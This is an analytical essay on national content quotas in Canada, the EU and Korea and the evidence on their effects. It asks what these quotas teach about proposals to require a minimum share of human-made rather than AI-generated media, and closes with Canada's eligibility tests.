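# Lessons from national content quotas for mandating human-made media

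## What content quotas are and who wants one for human-made work

A content quota is a legal requirement that a minimum share of what a service shows, plays or offers be of a protected kind. So far, quotas have nearly always protected national or regional work, such as Canadian songs on Canadian radio, European films on European television and Korean films in Korean cinemas. Governments usually adopted them in response to American competition. Importing American programmes cost European broadcasters less than producing their own, and governments that wanted a domestic industry did not trust the market to sustain one. Some artists' organisations now want similar quotas to protect work made by people rather than by AI systems.

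### The four parts of a quota

A quota consists of an eligibility test, a base, a percentage and a body that checks compliance. The eligibility test is the set of criteria for deciding whether a work counts. The base is the total to which the percentage applies, such as airtime, screening days or the titles in a catalogue. The body that checks compliance is usually a broadcasting regulator or a ministry, working from returns that the services file.

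The other parts of a quota can matter as much as the percentage, which is what most public argument is about. Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 titles, of which 320 count as European. Its share is 32%, so it clears a 30% minimum by 20 titles. If the legislator keeps the percentage but stops counting AI-generated titles as eligible, and 40 of the 320 are AI-generated, the share falls to 28%. The service must then swap 20 ineligible titles for eligible ones or add 29 eligible ones. If the legislator also removes the 40 titles from the total, the share is 280 out of 960, a little over 29%, and eight swaps are enough.

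This arithmetic works only if someone knows which 40 titles to strike out. A regulator checking nationality can ask for passports, contracts and company registrations, but no equally routine paperwork shows whether a person or a machine wrote a scene.

### Quotas in Canada, the EU and Korea

Going into a 2025 review of its radio policy, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) required commercial stations to draw at least 35% of the popular music they played each week from Canadian songs, identified by a test called MAPL (music, artist, performance, lyrics). French-language stations also had to draw 65% of their popular vocal music from songs in French. Private television stations had to give Canadian programmes half of the hours between 6 p.m. and midnight. The CRTC had also proposed a 5% radio quota for Indigenous music, phased in over five years. According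 to the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 25 septembre 2025* (2025), a speaker for the Indigenous Music Office said the office had first supported the phase-in. It changed its mind after meeting Indigenous broadcasters and music groups, because it now believed that Indigenous artists already made enough good music to fill the whole 5% at once. Setting any quota percentage requires a similar judgement about supply.

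The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which each member state must turn into national law, contains three quotas. Television broadcasters must reserve a majority of their transmission time for European works "where practicable", excluding time for news, sports events, games, advertising, teletext and teleshopping. They must also reserve at least 10% of the same time, or 10% of their programming budget, for European works by producers who are independent of broadcasters. On-demand services such as Netflix must ensure that European works form at least 30% of their catalogues and give those works prominence, meaning that viewers can easily find them. The on-demand quota has no such exclusions, so a cheap studio show counts as much as a feature film.

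These numbers came out of bargaining. *From 1989 Television Without Frontiers to 2026 AVMS Directive* (2026), a history by the Society of Audiovisual Authors, reports that the European Commission's 1986 proposal set the broadcasters' share at 30%, rising to 60% after three years. In 1989 governments accepted the "majority proportion" with its escape clause, which in the society's view made enforcement voluntary. For on-demand services, the Commission proposed 20%, and the 2018 law set 30%.

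How services have responded is disputed. In a later submission, *EU Commission consultation on the AVMS Directive* (2026), the Society of Audiovisual Authors, which represents screenwriters' and directors' collecting societies, cites figures from the European Audiovisual Observatory. In 2025 European works made up 32% of on-demand catalogues across the EU, against 48% for American ones. The society concludes that platforms do the bare minimum and that the 30% minimum has become a ceiling. The country figures fit that reading poorly, because the EU average seems to hide a good deal of over-compliance in some markets and a shortfall in others. France stood at 45%, Germany at 41% and Austria at 39%, while Bulgaria, Estonia, Greece and Hungary were among the countries below 30%. To address the shortfall, the society proposes making services report separately in each country where they operate.

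Korea's best-known quota requires cinemas to show Korean films on at least 73 days a year, a fifth of the year. Until July 2006 the requirement was 146 days. The quota is measured in days rather than titles or tickets, so a cinema can meet it entirely with long runs of two or three hits, and a Korean film counts the same whether the hall is empty or full.

### AI-generated and AI-assisted work

A quota for human-made work would have to sort works by how they were made, and the usual starting point is to distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted work. A work is AI-generated when an AI system produced all or a main part of its expression, usually from prompts. It is AI-assisted when people mainly made it and used AI tools for some of the tasks.

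The record industry has proposed two labels based on this distinction, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here*. An upper-case "AI" would mark a recording in which the technology made all or "the primary portion of the creative elements", and an AI lead vocal or a key AI instrumental performance would be enough to qualify. A lower-case "ai" would mark a recording "created substantially by humans" that used generative AI for some expressive elements. The labels are voluntary, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*, and artists, record labels and distributors would apply them to their own tracks.

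The two cases are hard to separate in the songs of the Spanish virtual group Las Nenas, which combine AI-made music with lyrics written by people. In a January 2025 email interview in *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025), a study by the Spanish society of authors and publishers (SGAE), the people behind the group credited the lyrics for its success and estimated that the songs were at least 50% human. SGAE's chief executive has since described Las Nenas as entirely artificial. Under the industry's labels, the songs would very probably fall in the upper-case category, because the music is a main part of a song whoever wrote the words. By contrast, a musician making an ordinary AI-assisted song composes and sings it, then uses AI to master the recording.

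Both cases occur in film. *The Brutalist* (2024) used voice software to correct the vowels in Hungarian lines spoken by Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones, and most people would readily call it AI-assisted. The Toronto collective shy kids made the short film *Air Head* (2024) from clips generated by OpenAI's video model Sora. People wrote and edited it, but images are a main part of any film, so it is AI-generated by the definition above.

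Audiences sometimes choose AI-generated work. On 13 November 2026 "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a ballad by an act called MEOMURU, became the first song made with AI to reach number one on the Top 100 of Melon, Korea's leading music streaming service. According to *YouTube draws line on AI music* (Pyo, 2026), it then won the weekly television music show *Inkigayo* on 29 November, ahead of the boy band Tomorrow X Together and the girl group Illit. It scored zero for album sales, social media and live voting, so its points presumably came mostly from people listening to it. One hit does not show that the typical AI track competes with the typical human one, and novelty may have helped, but it does show that listeners will not always keep AI songs off the charts without regulation.

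The vocabulary is still loose. Pyo calls the same song "AI-made" in one place and "AI-assisted" in another, and the headline uses "machine-voiced". If the lead vocal is synthetic, the song is AI-generated under the record industry's definition, no matter who wrote the melody. The song has earned no copyright royalties because the Korea Music Copyright Association, which collects them for songwriters, has no standards for registering AI-assisted works. The association introduced standards in August 2026 but withdrew them within weeks, after the culture ministry objected that it had not consulted enough people. Its chairman, Lee Si-ha, wants to admit songs with a substantial, leading human contribution and refuse songs made purely from prompts.

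Where the line falls matters a great deal to artists, because many already use AI tools. At a hearing on 30 November 2026, the Korean association said that 73.2% of the 572 members it surveyed had used AI in their work or planned to. In SGAE's survey of 1,257 Spanish music authors, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, 34% had used AI and another 17% expected to within a year. These figures do not measure heavy use. Most of the Spanish users said that they had only tried the tools in isolated experiments. SGAE's survey was also voluntary, with members invited by email, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a quota that counted only works made without AI would probably exclude some of the work of half the profession it was meant to protect. That is why the proposals so far aim, or at least seem to aim, at AI-generated work.

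### Who has asked for protection, and in what words

There are few explicit proposals for a quota on human-made work. The most direct comes from SGAE's chief executive, Cristina Perpiñá-Robert (2025), in the November opinion article *Creators want to embrace AI, but have deep fears*. She argues that European AI regulation should guarantee "a minimum quota of human creativity", just as Europe and Spain already have quotas to protect films and broadcasts in local languages. She welcomes AI-assisted works but says fully autonomous ones replace human work and should not enjoy the same protection. She does not specify a percentage, what it would apply to, or who would check compliance.

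Perpiñá-Robert presents the quota as one of three principles that follow from a survey of authors. The survey results in the article cover how many authors use AI, how many see it as a creative ally, and how much royalty income they could lose (up to 28% by 2028, on SGAE's forecast). None of these figures measures support for a quota, so the demand is better read as the position of a collecting society that can plausibly claim to know its members' interests.

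On 1 May 2026, the Society of Audiovisual Authors made a narrower proposal, closer to legislation, in its submission to the Commission. It asked lawmakers to "limit the qualification of European works to human-made works", so that AI-generated content could no longer benefit from the directive. This would change one of the four parts of an existing quota, the eligibility test. The society also proposed raising the percentage for on-demand services above 30% (it and others have named 40%) and narrowing the base to films and series by leaving out news, sport and games. Together these changes would make the quota much harder to fill.

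This is narrower than a quota for human-made work in general. It would stop a producer from filling the European share with cheap generated titles, but it would not benefit a film that people made in Hollywood or Seoul. It also would not limit the rest of a service's catalogue. With the minimum at 30%, a service could comply even if every other title came from an AI system. The wording admits "human-made" works and bans "AI-generated" ones, so an AI-assisted film like *The Brutalist* could fall on either side, depending on how a court interpreted "human-made".

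The directive covers television and on-demand video, and no EU rule reserves a share of a streaming service's songs, so music has no EU quota to which a human-made test could be added. In January 2024 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on music streaming by 532 votes to 61, with 33 abstentions. Its press release, *Music streaming sector*, mentions the possibility of quotas for European musical works. GESAC, which groups European authors' societies, would like the directive to cover music streaming if lawmakers reopen it. Neither change is aimed at AI, but either would create a rule to which a human-made requirement could be added.

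Other politicians have spoken of protecting human-made work without naming a quota. In June, the French Green deputy Marie-Charlotte Garin (2026) asked the culture minister in a written question, *Intelligence artificielle*, how the government would preserve a real place for human creation in the media and on platforms. Two weeks later, a parliamentary mission published its report, *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026). Its chapter on defending human creation covers public support for detection technology, a declaration scheme with certification, and conditions on subsidies. It notes that the scheme raises the question of hybrid works. None of the report's headings proposes a quota.

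The European Parliament's culture committee came next. Its own-initiative report, "Cultural and creative sectors in the age of AI", is a request to the Commission and has no legal force. The rapporteur, the Portuguese Christian Democrat Hélder Sousa Silva, had heard from artists' groups at a stakeholder meeting on 2 September 2026, including the 32 collecting societies behind the European Visual Artists' *EVA Statement* (2026). The committee adopted the report on 1 December by 21 votes with three abstentions. *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (Schlinger, 2026), an article in the trade magazine MusikWoche, lists some of the report's demands, including a transparent licensing market, a study of how AI affects market concentration and authors' bargaining power, and full compliance with copyright by publicly funded AI projects. The list doesn't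 include a quota. The full text may still mention one in passing, but a quota would have been an obvious demand to report. Sousa Silva said that human creativity must come first, and that the aim was to enforce existing rules and ask for targeted legislation only where clear gaps appeared.

### Where the EU review stands

The directive requires the Commission to deliver an evaluation by 19 December 2026 and to propose revisions where appropriate. The Commission began the work in November 2025 and consulted the public until 1 May 2026. In March the Society of Audiovisual Authors observed that nearly everyone involved was urging the Commission not to reopen the directive. Authors and producers feared losing the quotas in a renegotiation, while platforms feared heavier ones. Amazon argued that higher quotas could keep new services out of the market and would burden small countries with little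 production capacity most.

National media regulators took the other side on 30 July. In the European Media Board's *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (2026), they said that the directive needs revising, that the European quotas have proved effective, and that the definition of "European works" deserves further reflection. Rethinking that definition would be the most obvious way to introduce a human-made criterion, but the board did not propose one, and its summary mentions AI only in connection with the interfaces people use to find programmes. At that point the revision was still a plan, and there was no draft law showing how it would treat AI-generated work.

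The Commission is also preparing an AI strategy for culture, which it expects to publish in the first quarter of 2027. According to its call for evidence, *AI Strategy for the Cultural and Creative Sectors*, the strategy will probably be a communication, which is a non-binding policy paper. A legally binding human-made criterion would therefore have to come through the directive or through a new law that the Commission has not yet proposed.

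## Choosing the aim, and what national quotas have achieved

Anyone who drafts a quota for human-made work must first decide what it is for. Existing laws give little guidance, because most pursue several purposes at once. *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* (Provendier and Victory, 2019), a review of France's radio quota by two French deputies, lists five: defending the French language, exposing local work, supporting French production, promoting new talent and promoting diversity. *On Quotas as they are Found in Broadcasting Music* (Stein-Sacks, 2012), a report for the Canadian regulator, lists thirteen rationales from around the world, grouped under culture and commerce.

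Most of these purposes fall under four aims, each of which needs its own measure of success: income and jobs for creators, exposure for their work, cultural expression, and audience choice.

A quota meant to support income and jobs succeeds if creators earn more, or get more paid work, than they would have without it. Royalties, budgets and crew hours measure this, but the number of titles does not, because an industry can make more films while spending much less on each.

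Exposure depends on whether people watch or hear the work. A law can order airtime and screening days, but a song played to a tiny audience late in the evening can count as much toward a quota as one played at breakfast.

Cultural expression is the hardest aim to measure. The quota succeeds if, in a given language or tradition, people make and circulate works that would otherwise not exist or would stay unheard. The range of artists and new works is a better guide than the total share, because a few hits can fill a quota.

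If the aim is audience choice, the works a quota displaces matter as well as the works it adds. A quota restricts what a service may offer, so it adds to choice only if the service was leaving out works that people would have wanted. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee rejected demand as a test, saying that quotas exist to stimulate listening rather than to mirror what people already choose (testimony on openparliament.ca).

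### Did the quota build Korean cinema?

Korea offers the closest thing to an experiment, because its government cut a long-standing screen quota on a known date, 1 July 2006, to open the way for trade talks with the United States. The quota fell from 146 days to 73, but the cut was smaller in practice. Since 1996 cinemas had been able to get up to 40 days waived, so many owed only 106 (Kim 2011, *Impact of Cutback of Screen Quota in Korean Movie Market*). For those cinemas the requirement fell by 31%.

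The case for crediting the quota starts in 1988, when Hollywood studios gained the right to distribute their own films in Korea. The market share of Korean films fell to 15.9% by 1993, then climbed to 63.8% in 2006, a recovery very few countries have matched. Jin (2008), in *Cultural Coup d'Etat*, credits the quota with keeping Korean cinema going in between, while conceding that its exact effect is hard to assess. Kim proposes a mechanism. American studios recover their costs at home and can sell cinemas a blockbuster bundled with weaker titles. A Korean distributor with a few films has no such leverage, but the quota guarantees it at least some screens. Crews then get enough work to stay in the trade and improve.

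Parc (2016), in *The effects of protection in cultural industries*, disagrees with nearly all of this. The quota sets how many days a cinema must show Korean films, but it cannot make people buy tickets. An earlier limit on imports had held foreign titles to about a quarter of the films shown, yet they drew an average of 62.3% of admissions from 1965 to 1986, partly because producers filled the Korean share with cheap films. The screen quota may even have made competition tougher for Korean films, since cinemas with fewer days for foreign films would pick the strongest ones. Parc's main argument is that the 146-day rule was in force during both the stagnation of the late 1980s and the boom a decade later, so it cannot explain the change. Parc attributes the boom to the end of restrictions on who could import, produce and distribute films. This brought in the conglomerates, which learned from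 Hollywood how to finance, make and release films within one company.

Parc wrote with support from a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, and Kim openly favours the quota, so neither is neutral. The timing argument has merit, but it doesn't rule out that the quota kept an industry alive for the reforms to transform, which is roughly what Jin believes.

The most informative evidence on this point is a 2008 study by Park Min-su and Oh Jeong-il, summarised by Kim, of what individual cinemas showed from 1993 to 2004. During the slump of 1993 to 1998, cinemas that had not yet met their quota cut back on foreign films, compared with those that had. In the boom years the quota made no difference to the share of foreign films, so it seems to have constrained cinemas only during the slump. The Korean share was still only 25.1% in 1998, so most of its rise came after the quota had stopped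 making a difference. Park and Oh also found that cinemas in the slump met their quota by concentrating on a few likely hits, which reduced the variety of Korean films on show. Kim replies that the quota was meant to hold off Hollywood, not to ensure variety among Korean films.

### What happened after the cut

*The Effect of the Korean Screen Quota System on Box Office Performance*, published in the Journal of World Trade in 2008, found that the quota had not contributed to the box office of Korean films, whereas production budgets, reviews and the number of screens had. But a screen quota mainly works by getting films onto screens, so if the model held the number of screens constant, it excluded the main way the quota could have increased ticket sales.

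Kim compared films released in the three years before the cut (2003–05) with those released in the three years after it (2007–09). The study leaves out 2006 because the rule changed mid-year and distributors responded by releasing a backlog of unsold Korean films. Average admissions per Korean film fell 42%, from 1,107,218 to 640,110. Kim used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares films by rank and so is less distorted by the few hits that take most of the audience. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

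The average is misleading, though. Kim's data cover 222 Korean films before the cut and 342 after it. Total admissions to Korean films fell only 11%, from 245.8 million to 218.9 million. If Korean producers had again released 222 films and sold the same 218.9 million tickets, the average would have been about 986,000. Most of the 42% drop therefore comes from dividing a slightly smaller audience among many more films. Of the films released in 2007–09, 137 cost less than 1 billion won, including marketing, compared with 16 in 2005. This helps explain why the median film's audience fell from 544,594 to 77,265.

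The yearly figures Kim reports from the Korean Film Council are easier to interpret. The foreign-film column below is calculated from the admissions and market share of Korean films.

| Year | Korean films' share of admissions | Admissions, Korean films (millions) | Admissions, foreign films (millions) | Korean releases | Average production cost (billion won) | Screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
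| 2003 | 53.5% | 63.9 | 55.5 | 65 | 2.84 | 1,132 |
| 2004 | 59.3% | 80.2 | 55.0 | 74 | 2.80 | 1,451 |
| 2005 | 58.7% | 85.4 | 60.1 | 83 | 2.73 | 1,648 |
| 2006 | 63.8% | 97.9 | 55.6 | 108 | 2.58 | 1,880 |
| 2007 | 50.5% | 79.4 | 77.8 | 112 | 2.55 | 1,975 |
| 2008 | 42.1% | 63.5 | 87.4 | 108 | 2.07 | 2,004 |
| 2009 | 48.8% | 76.5 | 80.2 | 118 | 1.56 | 1,996 |

On these figures, Korean films' average market share fell from 57% to 47% between the two periods. In 2007, the first full year of the new rule, foreign films sold about 22 million more tickets than in 2006 and Korean films sold 18.5 million fewer, so audiences did switch. Parc argues that the cut cannot be to blame because foreign films did not gain what Korean films lost, citing foreign admissions that were almost flat from 2008 onwards, but that period starts after the 2007 jump.

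It is unclear whether they switched because of the new rule. Kim's comparison has no control group, so it attributes everything that changed between 2005 and 2007 to the quota. Kim also ran a regression on all films shown in Korea and found that, other things equal, films released after the cut drew about a third fewer viewers. That estimate covers American films as well as Korean ones, but a weaker quota should have helped the American films. In the same analysis, Kim found no effect on the number of Seoul screens a film obtained, although gains for American films and losses for Korean ones could have cancelled out.

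The size of the Korean share in 2006 is a further reason for doubt. Korean films took almost two thirds of all admissions that year, so few cinemas can have been showing them only because the law required it. A rule requiring Korean films on 40% of days, or 29% after waivers, does not constrain cinemas in such a market, and relaxing it should change little at first. By 2008 the share had dropped to 42%, and the old rule might have begun to constrain some cinemas, so if the cut did harm, it probably did so then.

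Several other things changed around the time of the quota cut. Investment in Korean films dropped sharply from 2006 to 2007, after six years of growth, and the films made on smaller budgets reached cinemas in 2008 and 2009. Parc offers this as an alternative to the quota explanation, but also says that investors pulled back because the business environment was in upheaval, and counts the quota cut as part of that upheaval. On that account, the cut did matter, because it helped make investors nervous. The number of screens grew by three quarters between 2003 and 2007 and then stopped, which can explain why cinemas had room for more small films but not why Korean films lost ground so suddenly. Piracy is another possible cause, since online copying was common in Korea in those years, but neither Kim nor Parc measured it. A ticket levy that began in 2007 helped Korean films by raising subsidies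 from 2–3% of the industry's value added to about 8%.

The recovery is probably the best argument against a large effect. Korean admissions rebounded strongly after 2009, with the quota still at 73 days.

Since then the Korean share has risen and fallen by far more than it did after the cut, without any change in the rule. The Asia Business Daily's *Screen Quota at Stake* puts the share at 51.3% of box office revenue in 2015 and in the low fifties for several years after. It jumped to 68.7% in 2020, when Hollywood held its films back during the pandemic, and was 32.3% for 2021 up to late August. In 2025 it was 41.1%, according to Manila Bulletin's *korean cinema industry posts worst post pandemic performance in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it rose to 63.9%, according to Korean Film Council figures in The Asia Business Daily's *First-Half Box Office Driven by Showbox, Revenue Soars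 41.9%* (2026). But by 27 August the Hollywood films "Spider-Man: Brand New" and "The Odyssey" had drawn 8.29 million and 7.2 million viewers, far more than any of the summer's three Korean releases. The Korea Times' *Why are Korean films struggling to compete in summer blockbuster race?* (2026) attributes the Korean films' weakness to a shortage of investment since the pandemic.

In 2021, Korean cinemas struggled to meet the quota because producers were postponing their releases. By 24 August, The Asia Business Daily reported, only about 30% of the country's auditoriums had shown Korean films on the 47 days needed to stay on course for the required 73. Lotte Cinema said that 60% of its branches were behind. The quota placed a duty on cinemas that were close to ruin, but none on the producers who were holding back films.

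### Evidence from other countries and from radio

The Korean evidence comes from one country and one quota cut, so comparisons across countries are useful, though much cruder. Choi, Min and Park (2019), in *Effects of Trade Barriers and Cultural Distance on the Domestic Market Share*, studied the film markets of 30 countries from 2001 to 2013. Trade barriers raised the share of domestic films, but by much less than a large home market did. Cultural distance also mattered. Their measure of barriers does not vary over time, so the result rests on comparing protected countries with open ones. They used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of barriers from other national differences, but these methods are reliable only if their assumptions hold. "Trade barriers" is also a broader category than quotas.

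The strongest evidence in favour of quotas comes from music. *Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010) relates the domestic share of pop charts in 22 countries, going back as far as 1960, to radio quotas, the arrival of local MTV channels and internet use. By their count, four of the countries had quotas: France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Moving from no quota to a 40% quota, the level in France, was associated with a rise in the domestic share of about 0.6 log points, or about 80%, enough to take a 25% share to 45%.

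They then checked whether the result was spurious. Radio quotas should not affect cinema, and they found no significant relation between the quotas and the domestic share of film revenue. They also tested whether each factor seemed to have an effect five years too early, which would suggest that something else was driving the trend. The quota result passed this test, but the MTV and internet results looked doubtful.

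The estimate depends on only four countries, and New Zealand is a questionable member of the group. Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, name it as a country without content quotas, and Stein-Sacks attributes the revival of its music mainly to government grants. Canada, too, combined its quota with public funding for recordings. Ferreira and Waldfogel also found that French songs gained ground in Belgium, where the French quota has no force. They take this as a sign that the protected music was good enough to pass a market test abroad, but it could equally mean that something other than the quota was helping French music in those years. Stein-Sacks reviewed public documents on about a dozen systems and found no conclusive evidence that quotas alone build a strong industry. Australia had a quota, yet nine of the ten songs its commercial stations played most in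 2011 were by American artists.

Kyle and Niu provide clearer evidence of how a quota changes what people hear. They analysed 11.5 million plays on 34 French stations between January 2013 and April 2016, in 15-minute blocks, together with audience figures. During the hours when the quota applied, stations played about 1.5 minutes more French-language music per block than at other times, against an overall average of 3.1 minutes. Fun Radio, a station for young listeners, played almost no French songs once the regulated hours ended. Within those hours, stations played about 10% less French music and 3% less English-language music when audiences were large, and filled the time with advertising and talk. On private stations, the audience for French songs therefore grew by less than the airtime those songs received. On public stations, which depend less on advertising, French songs reached more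 people than they would have if played evenly at the quota level.

The estimate of 1.5 minutes comes partly from comparing day with night, and stations might play different music at night even without a quota. Kyle and Niu allowed for audience size but not for every other difference between day and night. Still, French songs nearly disappeared from some stations outside quota hours, which makes it hard to believe that the rule had no effect. Before France legislated in 1994, French songs made up as little as 5% of the music on some stations, according to Provendier and Victory.

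More French airtime did not mean a wider range of French music. Some stations were filling 75% of their quota with only ten songs. In 2016 the legislature responded with a cap. If a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, their plays above that half do not count toward the quota. The regulator later found that four major stations were playing between 23% and 46% more different French-language titles. But the cap put French hits at a disadvantage, because stations could still repeat foreign songs as often as they liked. Between 2015 and the first half of 2019, French-language songs rose from 33 to 46 of the 100 most played, but fell from three to two of the top ten. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the quota is meant to promote hits or variety. The two deputies did not think anyone had established how far quotas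 cause the success of French songs, and they asked for a study.

All of this evidence concerns radio, and people can now listen online instead. Ferreira and Waldfogel's data end in 2007, before Spotify opened. *The Fat Lady Sings for Airplay Quotas*, from the British research foundation Nesta, compared their results with downloads, streams and pirated copies. It found a considerably lower domestic share online in France and Canada, the two countries where the quota had seemed to work best. The online listeners were probably younger than average and perhaps more cosmopolitan, so the gap may overstate the change. It still suggests that radio quotas raised the domestic share partly by limiting what people could easily hear, and that this effect weakens as people choose for themselves.

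### What carries over to human-made work

Countries adopted content quotas to counter the advantage of large foreign producers. Nearly all the cost of a film or recording is in making the first copy, so a studio with a huge home market can spend heavily on each work and still sell it cheaply everywhere. That advantage persists. American films took 62% of European cinema admissions in 2025 and European films 31%, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026). A quota for human-made work would address a different problem, competition from machine-made work that would be cheap to produce and available in almost any quantity.

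This weakens the best argument for the Korean quota, which is that protection gave Korean companies time to study how Hollywood worked and catch up with it. People who make films by hand cannot match the cost of generated ones except by using AI themselves. Korean producers are already moving in that direction. About eight in ten Korean commercial films lost money in 2025, and in The Asia Business Daily's *The '10 Million Viewer Fantasy' Is Over* (2026), an executive at Dexter Studio, a visual effects company, recommends leaving simple, repetitive tasks to AI. A film made that way would easily meet the national quota but might not meet a human-made one. A quota that protects against a permanent cost gap has no natural end date, and it becomes more expensive for the services as the gap widens.

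The cinema evidence from the 1990s carries over better. Where people still make most of what a service offers, a human-made quota would already be met when it took effect, as the Korean quota was during the boom. It would start to matter only when services began replacing human work on a large scale. That is reasonable for a floor, but an evaluation after two or three years would probably find no effect, and opponents would cite that as proof that the quota was useless.

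The income a quota can deliver depends on how creators are paid. Kyle and Niu explain that French radio stations pay 3% to 4% of their advertising revenue for music, whatever they play, and that collecting bodies divide the money according to airplay. Reserving a share of airtime therefore reserves close to the same share of the money, even when stations play the songs at quiet times. Stations also save nothing on these fees by switching to AI-generated music. Cinema income depends on ticket sales, so a film shown to meet a quota earns its makers almost nothing if almost no one watches it.

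Quotas are less likely to protect jobs. Korean producers released almost twice as many films in 2009 as in 2003, but the productions were much smaller, with the average cost down 45%. None of the studies above measured employment, and Kim lists it as future work. A minimum share also leaves the rest of the schedule open to AI-generated work, so it can only slow or limit job losses. Keeping employment at its present level would require a quota close to the share people make now, and services would object to that.

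Exposure is the aim with the best evidence. French stations played more French music because they had to, and some of it reached listeners who would not have heard it otherwise. A human-made quota on radio or television could plausibly do the same if the law measured the quota by audience, or at least applied it to the busiest hours. On a streaming service, users pick the songs, so making human-made music available does not guarantee that they will play it, as the Korean number one made with AI illustrates.

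A language quota protects a specific form of cultural expression. Even so, French-language album releases fell from 718 in 2003 to 158 in 2011, with the radio quota in force throughout, while more French singers turned to English (Stein-Sacks mentions easier export as one reason). "Human-made" is a much wider category that includes Hollywood films and English-language songs as well as Breton ones. A human-made quota could keep human authorship present in public life, but it would not help a small language unless legislators added the human-made requirement to a national or linguistic quota, as the Society of Audiovisual Authors proposes for European works.

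The audience-choice argument for a quota is weakest when people know that a song is AI-generated and prefer it anyway. It is stronger when they cannot tell, or when a service fills its schedule with generated work to save itself money. Korean distributors complained about something similar to the second case, saying that cinemas showed what suited the powerful supplier and audiences never got to compare. To make that case for AI, a legislator would need evidence that services favour generated work beyond what their users ask for.

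## How national quotas decide which works count

Whatever a quota's aim, officials must decide whether each work counts toward it. In existing systems they do this almost without watching or listening to the work. They check who held certain jobs, where those people live or their citizenship, who received the money and who owns the result. Canada has the most detailed tests, one for films and television programmes and one for songs. The EU's definition is looser, and Korea's is looser still.

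### Canada's points for programmes

The CRTC awards a production points when Canadians fill its key creative positions. In the long-standing version of the test, the director and screenwriter are worth two points each, and the two lead performers, director of photography, production designer, picture editor and composer are worth one each, for a total of ten. A production generally needs six points to qualify. If it has too few of these positions to reach six, Canadians must fill all of them.

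In November 2025, after 480 written submissions and a public hearing, the CRTC (2025) adopted a new test in Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2025-299. A producer would work through it roughly like this:

1. A Canadian production company must make the programme.
2. At least 75% of the service costs must go to Canadians. These costs include the crew and rentals, but not the pay of producers and key creative people. At least 75% of post-production costs must pay for services that Canadians or Canadian companies provide in Canada.
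3. Canadians must keep at least 20% of the copyright.
4. If Canadians own more than half of the copyright, the production needs 60% of the points possible, a Canadian director or screenwriter, and a Canadian in one of the two lead roles. If they own between 20% and half, it needs 80% of the points, and both the director and the screenwriter must be Canadian.

The CRTC also lengthened the list of positions. A live-action production can now have up to 14 points, because a showrunner (the creative head of a series) adds two, the heads of costume, make-up and hair share one, and the directors of visual and special effects share another. Animation has its own list of 15. The CRTC moved from a fixed number of points to a percentage because small productions and documentaries often have no composer or designer. Positions that a production does not use drop out of the calculation.

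In an example from the CRTC, a drama uses a director, a screenwriter, two leads, a director of photography, a composer and an editor, worth nine points in all. If only the director, the screenwriter and the first lead are Canadian, the drama scores five out of nine, or 55.6%, and fails. If the composer is also Canadian, it scores six out of nine, or 66.7%, and passes. The CRTC does not round up.

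The copyright condition is new to the CRTC's test and was a compromise. The Canadian Media Producers Association wanted independent Canadian producers to own all of the copyright, while Netflix and the Motion Picture Association of Canada, which represents the large American studios, opposed any compulsory share. The CRTC took the 20% minimum from Canada's co-production treaties and did not set how long Canadians must keep their share. The federal tax credit is much stricter and requires a Canadian company to hold all of the copyright for 25 years.

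The new test needs regulations to take effect. In February 2026 the CRTC (2026) published draft regulations that would start on 1 September 2026 or on the day of registration, whichever was later. On 21 June the old definition was still in the Government of Canada's *Television Broadcasting Regulations, 1987* (1987), which had not changed since November 2023. It is unclear whether the new regulations were registered by 1 September. The six-point test governed applications until at least the end of August, and it still does if the new regulations remain unregistered. Programmes that qualified under the old rules keep their status either way.

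### MAPL and the Bryan Adams album

Canada judges songs by four yes-or-no criteria, known as MAPL. A song earns the M if a Canadian composed all of the music, the A if the principal performer is Canadian, the P if it was recorded wholly in Canada or the artist performed it there in a live broadcast, and the L if a Canadian wrote all of the lyrics. A song generally needs two letters to count as Canadian. Recordings from before 1972 need only one, as do instrumental performances of Canadian compositions.

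In 1991 Bryan Adams, one of Canada's biggest stars, released *Waking Up the Neighbours*, which included the worldwide hit "(Everything I Do) I Do It for You". Its songs failed the test, a result many Canadians found absurd. Adams had written them with the producer Robert John "Mutt" Lange, who was not Canadian. The regulation required a Canadian to have composed all of the music and written all of the lyrics, so the songs met neither the M nor the L criterion. Much of the recording took place in England, so they met only the A criterion and not the P. Canadian stations could play the album as often as they liked, but its songs did not count toward their quota.

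The CRTC responded by adding a rule for collaborations. A song with the A or the P now also qualifies if a Canadian holds at least half of the credit for both music and lyrics in the records of a performing rights society. The rule covers songs recorded or performed live after 1 September 1991, so it came too late for Adams's album. The hit might not have qualified anyway, because it had a third writer, the American composer Michael Kamen. If the three shared the credit equally, Adams had only a third.

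The CRTC fixed its rule by adopting a better measure, the shares of songwriting credit that performing rights societies were already collecting, rather than letting its staff recognise obviously Canadian records by ear. The societies need accurate shares in order to pay people, and a writer who gives away credit to help a song qualify also gives away royalties.

The CRTC has since tried to loosen MAPL. Heart FM's *CRTC updates definition for Canadian radio content* reported that the regulator, then chaired by Ian Scott, had announced new criteria under which more songs would count. But in November 2025 the CRTC was still referring producers to the definition in the *Radio Regulations, 1986*, and Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026) listed the revised definition among the larger issues that the CRTC's radio decisions had apparently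 not settled. The four-letter test therefore seems to be still in force, though a decision later in 2026 could have changed that.

The four MAPL criteria don't mention AI, but they have some effect on whether songs made with it count as Canadian. If software composes the music, no Canadian has composed all of it, so the song should fail the music criterion (M). It can still qualify with a Canadian lyricist and a Canadian singer. With a synthetic singer, it would meet only the lyrics criterion (L) and would also need to meet the performance criterion (P). The drafters had no reason to consider whether a voice that nobody performed can have been "recorded" in Canada.

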